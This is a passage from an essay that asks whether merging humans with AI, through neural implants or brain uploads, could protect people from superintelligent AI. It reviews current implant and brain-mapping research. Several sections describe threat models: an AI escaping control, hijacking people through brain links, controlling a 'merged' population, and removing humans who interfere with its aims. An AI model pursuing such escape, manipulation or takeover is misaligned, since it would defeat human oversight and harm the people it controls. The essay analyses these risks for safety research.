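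Altman needs a stronger claim, that merging itself would give people and AI shared interests. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reads him as saying that people must become digital beings, since a superintelligent AI can't become a biological human. But two digital minds could still have different aims, just as people do. niplav thinks a connection could make matters worse. If the person doesn't share the AI's aims and can interfere with them, the AI has a reason to remove the person or their ability to interfere. Merging therefore helps only if the AI's aims are already acceptable.

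The first premise is weaker if people use neural interfaces only to keep an AI in check, because they don't need to be as capable as the AI to do that. niplav lists several ways this might work. The AI could propose outcomes, read from the person's brain how desirable each one seems, and pursue those that rate highest. The person might follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and catch it when it went wrong. Or engineers could leave long-term planning, where bad aims might do the most harm, to the person and have the AI handle only the short term.

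They do require an AI that doesn't resist supervision, and niplav notes that someone at a keyboard could probably do the same things more slowly. So an interface might make good safety methods work better, but it wouldn't replace them. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of interface research for AI safety by a factor of about 1.5, with little confidence in the number. They still preferred other kinds of safety research.

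Yudkowsky and Soares also want to enhance people, even though they think that keeping up with superintelligence is hopeless. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, they suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might begin to recognise their own flaws accurately. Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard, long before satellites made its effects on clocks easy to see. Making superhuman AI safe may require the same rare skill, if people can't safely learn from their mistakes. The enhanced researchers wouldn't need to match the AI's power, but they would have to finish their work before dangerous AI arrived, whereas merger as a defence would only have to be ready when it did.

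### What a slow takeoff changes

The second premise is most plausible if the first superhuman AI determines humanity's future. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect. It assumes that the first AI to pass some key threshold could wipe out humanity if it were hostile, and that if it were friendly it could stop any hostile AI from arising or doing harm. The threshold might be the point at which an AI can keep improving itself without help. A tiny difference in ability could determine whether an AI reaches that point. In Yudkowsky's example, self-improvement can continue indefinitely if each improvement leads on average to 1.0006 more, but it dies out after about 1,700 improvements if the average is 0.9994.

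If takeoff is slow, people would have more time to develop merger. The first human-level systems might be no more dangerous than unusually able people, and a single one could not cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky concedes that in that case a majority of friendly AIs might protect humanity from a few hostile ones, much as law-abiding people contain criminals. As more people merged, they could strengthen that majority. If so, merger would not need to be mature when AI first becomes superhuman.

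The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the second premise. People must still be powerful enough by the time AI could escape control, and a slow takeoff only delays that time, as in the 2039 column of the table. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly merger progresses. AI would also be improving during those years, so merged people would have to improve faster.

A slow takeoff could also cause a less noticeable loss of control. The Conversation predicts that machines will soon make medical decisions that no human team could understand. If people get used to relying on such decisions in medicine, and then in business and government, they may have little control left by the time they can merge with machines. In that case no system would ever "escape", and the date *A* would be hard to identify even in hindsight.

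Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were more likely than not, though he admitted that he couldn't calculate this from any confirmed theory. His case for preparing for them doesn't depend on the exact odds. Safety methods that would work in a fast takeoff should also work in a slow one, but methods that need a slow takeoff could fail catastrophically in a fast one. Merger in the 2030s or 2040s is a method that needs a slow takeoff. The takeoff may turn out to be slow, but people would have to know this before they relied on merger, and Bostrom thought progress towards AI might be discontinuous.

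### AI that builds the merger technology

The third premise, that independent AI will come first, is a claim about the state of the technologies, and the evidence on it follows. If it is true, the fourth premise may seem obvious, since people can't use a technology that doesn't exist yet.

But the gap could be shorter than if human engineers worked alone. People could keep the first superhuman AI under control and have it design the brain link, as Kurzweil expects. The controls would only have to last until merger was ready. Suppose that mature merger would otherwise take from 2029 to 2045, and AI triples the pace of the work. The sixteen years would shrink to a little over five, and merger would mature in 2034. If the controls failed in 2036, people would already have merged and could look after themselves.

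This plan assumes that somebody has already solved the control problem without merger, at least for those five years. If control fails during that time, the unfinished devices can't restore it.

The plan also needs AI that people can trust with an unusually sensitive job. niplav points out that an AI with access to someone's nerve cells might hijack the person and use them to run more copies of itself. People have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech and text, but none at resisting direct attacks on their neurons. An interface that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger, but it would also leave out the incoming signals that make machine intelligence part of a person's thinking. Engineers would therefore have to check a design they may not fully understand, made by an AI they are guarding because they don't trust it. Human trials would also take time, because even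 a fast-thinking AI would have to wait ten years to learn what an implant does to its users after ten years.

If people had an AI that deserved this much trust, they could ask it to work on AI safety directly. Yudkowsky thought that success with Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem, which would include brain links.

Still, the plan shows that the argument's conclusion is slightly too strong. Temporary safeguards are easier to imagine than permanent ones. If they would hold for six years and fail in the seventh, merger that arrived in the sixth might save people by taking over as the defence, which would be more than "a later benefit". But merger would have to match AI that had been improving for six years, and people would still need a different defence until it arrived.

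### Four possible orders

Suppose first that mature merger arrives in 2035 and independent superhuman AI does not arrive until 2045. The date condition then holds, and merged people would have ten years to work out how to control AI or to agree not to build it. Whether merged people would themselves be dangerous to others is a separate problem.

They would have to use those years well, because building AI would be getting easier. By Kurzweil's estimates, running an upload takes a thousand times more computing than matching a brain's abilities, so a world with many uploads would have plenty of hardware for AI. Yudkowsky counts extra computing power as a net loss for safety, since it lets less sophisticated programmers succeed at building AI without helping them make it friendly. AI developers could get brain links too, and niplav thinks that if the links made everyone cleverer but no wiser,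 the benefit would roughly cancel out. A brain link may also create the danger it was meant to guard against, because if its machine part is good enough to make a person superhuman, someone could probably run that part without the person.

The outcome is hardest to judge when merger and independent AI arrive almost together. Suppose volunteers with brain links start to outthink everyone else in January 2036, and an independent AI does so in March. Merger would seem to have won, and in a fast takeoff a two-month lead might be enough. Yudkowsky describes two AI projects that solve the same scientific problem three days apart. The one that then gets advanced nanotechnology six hours before the other can shut its rival down. The volunteers could win in the same way, but only if they found and stopped every dangerous AI project within two months. They would be acting on behalf of a public that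 has no links and may not have agreed to this. If they failed, the AI would face only a handful of enhanced people, because a merged society would take years more to appear.

In a slow takeoff, merger would probably do the most good if it arrived at about the same time as superhuman AI. Several AI systems and several groups of people would hold power, and none could defeat the rest. Even doubling the speed at which people could inspect an AI system might let them catch a dangerous one in time.

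In the third case, AI comes first and people keep it under control. They are safe without merging, and can take their time deciding whether to merge, with the AI's help in designing and testing the devices. Musk's warning that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind" applies to this case. Many people would share the feeling, and some would surely merge to take part in decisions they could otherwise only watch. But being left behind in a benign world means losing importance, and people don't need a defence against that in the way they need one against extinction. Merger might still protect people from one another if a government or company they had reason to fear had sole control of the AI. But they would probably have to get their brain links from that government or company, since it would control the AI that could design them.

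The fourth case is the one people most want protection against. Suppose that an AI escapes control in 2031, and by 2040 it runs most of the laboratories and factories that could make a brain link. The AI would then almost certainly decide whether and how people merge. If it had no use for people, it would have no reason to build the links. If it wanted obedient workers, it might build links for everybody and control the "merged" population through them. A kinder AI might offer links that worked just as Kurzweil hopes, and let anyone refuse, but its kindness would have protected people before any of them merged.

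Asking patients for consent would not protect them much. No surgeon or regulator would understand the device as well as the AI that designed it, so patients would have to rely on the AI's own account of what the device would do to them. And if nanobots took over a patient's thinking as gradually as Kurzweil imagined, the patient wouldn't notice the change, even if the nanobots came from an AI with other aims.

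## Neural interfaces: what merger would need and what devices do now

Mature merger would require a neural interface that adds to a person's thinking. The more modest implants in today's clinical trials detect what a paralysed patient is trying to do, and a computer carries it out.

### Movement, sensation and thought

Suppose a doctor with a neural interface can't work out what is wrong with a patient. If the interface only reads intended movement or speech, she can ask an AI without typing, but she has to read the answer on a screen. If it also stimulates her brain to produce sensations, she might see the answer float in front of her, or feel a lump through a robot's fingertips. She would still have to understand the answer and decide whether to believe it. If the interface added to thought itself, the diagnosis and the reasons for it would occur to her as they might to a colleague who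 had treated a hundred such cases.

Only an interface that adds to thought would be the kind of merger the defence requires. A doctor who sees an AI's answer appear in the air in front of her is still consulting an independent AI, even if it's faster than using a phone.

### What implants do in 2026

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By late November the company counted more than 30, Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports. Oreskovic's September figure of "roughly a dozen" was therefore well out of date. In 2025, when Neuralink had only seven participants, The Debrief put the number of people with brain–computer interfaces at fewer than 100 worldwide. At about that time, Neurotech Reports, which covers the industry, noted that Neuralink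 had far fewer users than Blackrock Neurotech, an older company.

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, and a robot inserts its 1,024 electrodes into the brain on flexible threads. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, only 10–15% of the electrodes worked in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, after some threads pulled back, and 39% worked in the second. Neuralink then made changes, and says 18 of the next 20 participants had a better signal.

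Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own publications, reports that several participants have sent a computer 8 to 10 bits per second by thought alone, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.) One participant passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for as much as 17 hours a day, and another has fed himself with a robotic arm. Neuralink reports no serious harm from the device. All these results come from the company itself, and the performance figures are the best achieved, with no average given for the whole group.

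BrainGate, a university research consortium, has a comparable result. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one participant with a spinal cord injury and another with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Both typed at home by attempting to move their fingers, after calibrating the system with as few as 30 sentences. One reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. Part of that accuracy comes from a language model that corrects the output by predicting likely sentences.

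*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), provides a common measure for comparing these speeds with those of people who aren't paralysed. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. At five characters a word, the speeds are as follows.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |
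| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Earlier speech interface that Zheng and Meister cite | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator reading aloud | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink's 10 bits per second comes from moving a cursor, so it doesn't mean that its users write as fast as an expert typist. Paradromics, another competitor, claims more than 200 bits per second for its Connexus implant, but its test measured how much information the device collects, which may be far more than a person could express with it.

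Devices that send sensation into the brain are further behind, apart from cochlear implants, which have long let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. Neuralink's Blindsight would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people through a chip with 1,680 channels. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*, Musk said in January 2026 that it was ready for its first patient, pending regulatory approval, and that its resolution would be low at first. Earlier retinal implants are a discouraging precedent. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that after decades of work every patient who had one was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business.

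None of these projects tries to add to thought.

### Musk's and Altman's case

Musk says Neuralink is meant to solve "a bandwidth problem" between people and AI, because fingers are too slow. An AI can take in a book while its user types a sentence. If people stay that slow, he argues, there will be less and less reason for machines to wait for them, and people will stop mattering. He says a high-bandwidth link would let people live in "symbiosis" with AI. In 2024 he predicted that Neuralink's users would exceed the world record for communication by implant "by orders of magnitude" within years.

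Altman makes a looser claim. He writes that the merge will probably come sooner than most people think, but gives no date of his own. He also writes that people could plug in electrodes or "just become really close friends with a chatbot", so his version of the merge doesn't require a neural interface.

As evidence that the merge has already begun, he says that phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admits that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. If this is merging, the machine steers the person, and a defence against AI would need the opposite.

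Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build the hardware. The company raised a seed round of about $252 million in January 2026, led by OpenAI. It aims to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons, and to use ultrasound to carry signals through the tissue. This could reach more of the brain than threads do, without an implant in brain tissue. But Merge Labs started as a research laboratory with no product to test on patients, so it is years behind Neuralink.

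It will also have to show that ultrasound is precise enough. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, compares the problem to reading a number plate with a police speed camera. The plate has only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels couldn't read it. Similarly, a device may need a very detailed recording of the brain to extract even a simple intention. The point is sound, though Angle has an interest in making it because his company makes electrode implants.

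### The bottleneck objection

Bostrom objected to the idea in the second chapter of his 2014 book. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to making sense of them. He argued that sending in more data would hardly help anyone think or learn faster, because the rest of the brain would be as slow as before. Healthy people can also get most of the benefits of an implant, such as internet access, by using a computer outside the body, with much less risk.

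Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising cards. Their figures for individual tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, a small spread compared with the roughly one billion bits that the senses take in each second.

Zheng and Meister's best evidence that the brain itself is slow comes from people who memorize a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. It answers an objection Musk could raise, that the other measurements only show how slow the hands are. In one record attempt, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so knowing which one it is takes about 65 bits, and the competitor took them in at about 12 bits per second. That is hardly faster than typing, although the hands had little to do. Zheng and Meister suggest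 that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, through which they predict he would communicate at about 10 bits per second.

That prediction may be too confident. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a biomedical engineer points out that all these measurements come from people acting through an ordinary body. The brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. Neuralink's results don't settle the question, because its best users are about as fast as people with a mouse. Zheng and Meister would expect that, but so would anyone who knew that the implant imitates a mouse.

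Jiang sees another limit that would remain even with the faster stream. Someone answering a rude email may think of several insults and decide against all of them. An implant that read deeply enough would pick up the insults too, so the writer would have to confirm which words to send. Better prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, but the writer still has to decide what to say, and more electrodes won't speed that up much.

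Angle's company sells high data rates, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he largely accepts the objection. He writes that if behaviour runs at under 100 bits per second, a modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person decides to do. He defends fast interfaces because blind people may want to see their children's faces instead of hearing a description, and paralysed people may want to move an arm themselves instead of telling a robot to do it. These are good reasons to build implants for patients, but they give little support to Musk's hope of keeping up with AI.

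### A typist and a language model

As a round figure for illustration, a language model might write 75 words a second, though speeds vary a good deal between systems. At five characters a word and one bit per character, that is 375 bits per second, about 37 times as much as Zheng and Meister's expert typist produces. The model would write a 9,000-word report in two minutes. The typist would need 75 minutes to type it, and a listener would need 56 minutes to hear it read aloud. Even if an implant made the typist three times as fast, typing the report would take 25 minutes. A company can also run a thousand copies of the model at once.

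The comparison doesn't measure quality. Bits measure how unpredictable a text is, so a page of random letters would score higher than a page of Darwin. The comparison also leaves out the work that a brain or a model does without expressing it.

More importantly for safety, people can control a great deal with very few bits. "Stop" is a single yes-or-no choice, and a manager can direct a large project with a few sentences a day. Slow output alone would not make people lose control. Knowing when to say "stop" is harder. Zheng and Meister's highest figure for reading is 45 bits per second, so a person checking the model's work could read only about an eighth of it, and a tiny fraction of what a thousand copies wrote. An interface that sent text straight to the brain wouldn't help unless the person could also understand it faster.

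### An interface that adds processing

An interface might do some of the thinking itself, so that little has to pass through the bottleneck. This gives defenders of merger a better reply than higher bandwidth does. For example, a chess player's implant could check each move as soon as she thinks of it and warn her if it would lose a piece. Identifying one of 32 legal moves takes five bits, and the warning takes one, so both fit within 10 bits per second. The implant could do millions of calculations between receiving the move and sending the warning, and she would play far better even though her brain was no faster.

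Bostrom's objection to faster links doesn't rule this out. But the chess program would play even better without her. To improve her thinking in general, the machine would have to take over work that involves nearly all of the brain. Bostrom calls such a device a "whole brain prosthesis" and says that it is just another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build one could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery. If he is right, such an interface can't arrive before human-level AI, because it would have to contain one.

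A smaller addition, such as an implant that only let people follow several lines of thought at once, might avoid this problem. Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that people can't already do this, since a simulated circuit that makes simple decisions needs just 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. The limit may lie in how the brain organises its work, in which case a modest device could lift it, or it may be so deeply built in that no extra hardware would help. Engineers can't know what to build until somebody finds out what causes the limit.

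They would also have to connect the device to a particular person's thoughts. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom argues that brains have no standard format for concepts, so one person's concepts can't simply be downloaded into another's brain. Jiang finds a similar difficulty with physical skills. Copying a pattern of brain activity from a pianist would not make somebody else a pianist, because the pattern fits the first pianist's hands, muscles and years of corrected mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice, and Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to write in. But an implant that needed years of training to work with its user's mind would lengthen the gap.

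### From a first trial to wide use

Neuralink's history gives some idea of how long the medical route takes. Musk founded the company in 2016 and predicted at least four times from 2019 that human trials were about to begin, according to Virgin Radio Dubai. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected Neuralink's first application in 2022. It approved a first human study in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024.

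In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, the kind that normally supplies the main evidence for approving a device. The trial is open only to a limited number of people with ALS, and the FDA's permission does not allow the company to sell the implant. Neuralink has taken ten years to reach this stage with a device that only reads intended movement.

Growth has also been slower than Musk hoped. He announced that 2026 would bring high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. By the company's own counts, the number of participants rose from 21 to a little over 30 in the ten months after January. If it doubled every year from there, it would pass a million in about 2041 and a hundred million in about 2048. This projection is crude because trials deliberately limit the number of users, and sales could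 grow much faster after approval. But implants would need several years of much faster growth to be in wide use by the late 2030s.

Healthy people would also have to want a brain implant. Surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and Bostrom cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such risks to communicate. An interviewee in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on the ethics of brain implants says that, for everyone else, a device that just supplies information has to be "a lot better than smartphones".

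Medical use could lower this barrier. Surgeons will get better with practice, and a treatment for failing memory might gradually become an enhancement for people with average memory. Merge Labs and Subsense hope to make the operation less invasive or avoid it. If they succeed, far more people might be willing to use a neural interface, although regulators would still want to know how years of use affect a healthy brain.

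The devices described so far at least have a design, but no interface that adds to thought has reached its first trial. If one began that trial in January 2030 and then moved at Neuralink's pace, it would get permission for a pivotal trial in late 2032, with about thirty users.

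## Brain emulation: what has to be built and how far it has come

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the problem of connecting a device to a person's thoughts, because all the thinking would happen in the computer. But it would require far more information about the brain than any implant collects. As of late 2026, researchers have complete wiring maps of fruit flies, and one fly model has predicted feeding and grooming well. They have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain.

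### The 2008 roadmap and the 2025 report

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) presents a roadmap that followed an Oxford workshop with experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing. Technicians would preserve a brain and scan it finely enough to show the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. Software would then turn the scans into a model by tracing every cell, finding its synapses, identifying its type and estimating how it responds to signals. A computer would run the model, along with a virtual body and surroundings.

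The plan rests on the hypothesis that engineers need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour one would expect from the original, not that it match the original exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two perfect copies of a brain would soon diverge.

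An emulation must still work in the same way as the brain. In this usage, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes.

The roadmap concluded that microscopes needed only a modest improvement in resolution, according to a passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation*. Automating the scanning and image processing would be harder, and working out how the neurons function would take "a research push". That last problem is still unsolved, and Zanichelli and colleagues gave it much more weight in their 2025 review of the field. The three capabilities they describe are recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and running the model in a body. They combine scanning and translation into a single mapping task and add recording, which had no chapter of its own in 2008.

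Engineers need recordings of neural activity to measure how strongly and how fast neurons respond, which a map of their connections doesn't show. They also need the recordings to check the finished model.

### Wiring maps

To map a brain's wiring, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as merging two cells into one.

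*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Earlier complete maps covered a worm with about 300 neurons and a fly larva with about 3,000. Proofreading the adult map took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

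That map came from a female and left out the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. In June 2026, another team published a map of about 160,000 neurons that joins the brain and nerve cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

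| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once in a living animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, from several individuals | About half |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | A tiny sample, in patients |

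Even the human sample is mostly a draft. Of roughly 16,000 cells that researchers identified in it, they have fully proofread 104.

### What a mouse map would cost

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has more than 1,200 times as many as a mouse. In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press and written by a co-author of the 2025 report, gives the main figures. Imaging would take twenty microscopes running continuously for about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

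Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is 3,000 times the work that went into the fly, for 500 times as many neurons. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so each one takes more tracing and leaves more room for error.

According to the Asimov Press essay, those figures once made brain emulation seem absurd, but a full map of a mouse brain now looks possible in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can now embed brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so a light microscope can show details that used to require an electron microscope. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons produce random combinations of marker proteins, which act as barcodes and make neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. Google has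 released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that does much of the proofreading.

In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) says E11 Bio expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth. It expects better software to cut the cost of aligning the images and tracing cells by a factor of 10 to 100, from the $800 million in Payne's version of the Wellcome figures. Even with the largest of these savings, a $100 million project would have only about $70 million left for proofreading, so proofreading would have to become roughly 100 to 300 times cheaper than Wellcome estimated.

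Zanichelli and colleagues think that with the latest AI tools, proofreading costs about as much as imaging, at least for pieces of brain of around a cubic millimetre. But a mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that, and E11 Bio's pilot study covered only part of one region. Payne plans for the volume that E11 Bio can image to grow about tenfold a year for five years. If it grew fivefold a year instead, the same total growth would take a little over seven years.

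Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a detailed scan would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human brain. If a mouse map costs $100 million and costs rise in proportion to the data, a human map would cost $200 billion to $280 billion. The price would probably fall before anyone tried. Payne thinks that once the equipment exists, further mouse maps might cost as little as $10 million each, which at the same ratio would bring a human map down to $20 billion to $28 billion.

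Barcoding requires neurons to make the marker proteins themselves, so someone who wanted an upload would presumably need a genetic treatment that reached nearly all of their neurons while they were still alive. More money may not solve this problem. Without barcodes, engineers would have to rely more on software like PATHFINDER.

### Running the model

Computers are closer to ready than brain maps are. A single graphics chip can already run a model of an insect's whole nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one such chip would be fast enough to run a mouse model but would lack the memory, since the model needs one to two terabytes and the chip holds 288 gigabytes.

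If each neuron needed the same resources, emulating a human brain would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. It would also take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, well below the 10¹⁹ that Kurzweil allowed for an upload. But these figures assume fairly simple models of neurons. A faithful emulation would need vastly more computation if it had to track individual molecules.

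Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons. According to Asimov Press, it used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120th of the brain's speed. The researchers guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model shows that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but it is not a copy of any person's mind.

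### Why a wiring map is not an emulation

Jakob Macke, who helped build a model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a connectome shows how information *could* flow from one point to another. It doesn't show which route the brain uses. To find out, researchers have to turn the connectome into a running model, and it lacks most of the information they need to do that.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the adult fly brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used a map of the brain's wiring to determine which neurons connect and by how many synapses. They relied on other software to predict, from the microscope images, which chemical each neuron releases and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They gave all the neurons the same values for almost everything else.

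Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts. When a connected neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells, and the voltage then leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The model's only adjustable number is the strength of a single synapse, which is set at 0.275 millivolts for the whole brain.

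Even this crude model worked surprisingly well. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis for feeding. Activity reached MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths.

They then tested predictions on live flies, using light to switch on chosen neurons. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would activate MN9, and ten of those made flies lift the proboscis. Four types that the model predicted would not activate MN9 also made flies lift it. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% agreed with the experiments.

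That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Of the 106 cell types, 92 have no effect on the proboscis, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for all 92. Without that experiment, the model was 84% accurate, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

The model could also predict things that the map alone does not show. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Based on the map, either group might activate that neuron. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this.

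Some of the model's failures come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so switching on a neuron that inhibits others has no effect. In a living fly, that neuron may quiet a cell that was inhibiting a third one. The model also wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea wasn't needed for feeding. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene in these cells that helps make neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can act over long distances, feeding was impaired much as it was when they silenced the cells. The wiring map doesn't show where such messengers go. The model also lacks hunger and other internal states, and it can't learn because its connections never change.

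Researchers can estimate some of the missing numbers without measuring them. In a model of the fly visual system, Macke's group kept the measured wiring fixed and adjusted the unknown properties until the model could detect motion. The model then correctly predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different sights, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Researchers can evidently infer a great deal about function from wiring, at least in flies.

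### Eon Systems' uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself, turns towards food and eats. The company announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal".

Most of the parts already existed. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант lists among them the 2024 fly map, Shiu's model, the model of the fly's vision, a virtual fly body and a physics engine. Shiu now works for Eon. The company connected the parts in a loop. The body's sensors feed the brain model, whose activity moves the body, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up.

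The weakest part is the connection from brain to body. The 2024 map leaves out the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, and no map includes the muscles. Eon's engineers therefore had to devise their own way to turn brain activity into movement. According to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, they admitted choosing some of these links "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand, and said that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative". They also warned against taking the work as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. These caveats are fair, but they contradict the company's announcement.

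Eon's publicity also gave a figure of 95%, which some reports took for the accuracy of the emulation. Троицкий вариант points out that this number isn't in Shiu's paper. It may come from the experiment with 106 cell types, in which the model was right about 101. If so, it measures how well the model predicts one movement of the proboscis.

A lifelike walk, like the one in the video, is poor evidence that a brain has been emulated. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington released a "digital sphinx", described in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. The group connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body through a small extra network trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. The sphinx walked convincingly, even though a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm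 has neurons in total.

After the male fly map came out in September, enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains why these aren't uploads either. The map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not the strength or speed of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell.

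Mineault also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect don't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had trained too heavily on one track and couldn't play others, so it was making little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself until it performed the task. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in such cases. But he thinks the newer maps could greatly improve simulations, because they include the nerve cord.

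Eon's fly counts as a "whole brain" by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, which requires at least 90% of the neurons, because Shiu's model has about 91%. But it leaves out too much of how those neurons work to be more than a partial brain emulation. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Even optimists expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take much longer than that.

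### Recording a living brain

Recordings could supply much of what the maps lack. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain. (A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires.) The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm.

Even those recordings miss a lot. Most use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active. They take 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Sessions last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record from only a few thousand neurons.

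Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain "extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". They think physical limits may cap how many neurons researchers can record at once, so a complete recording of a human brain may never exist. Mapping doesn't face this limit, because researchers can work through dead tissue over as long a period as they need.

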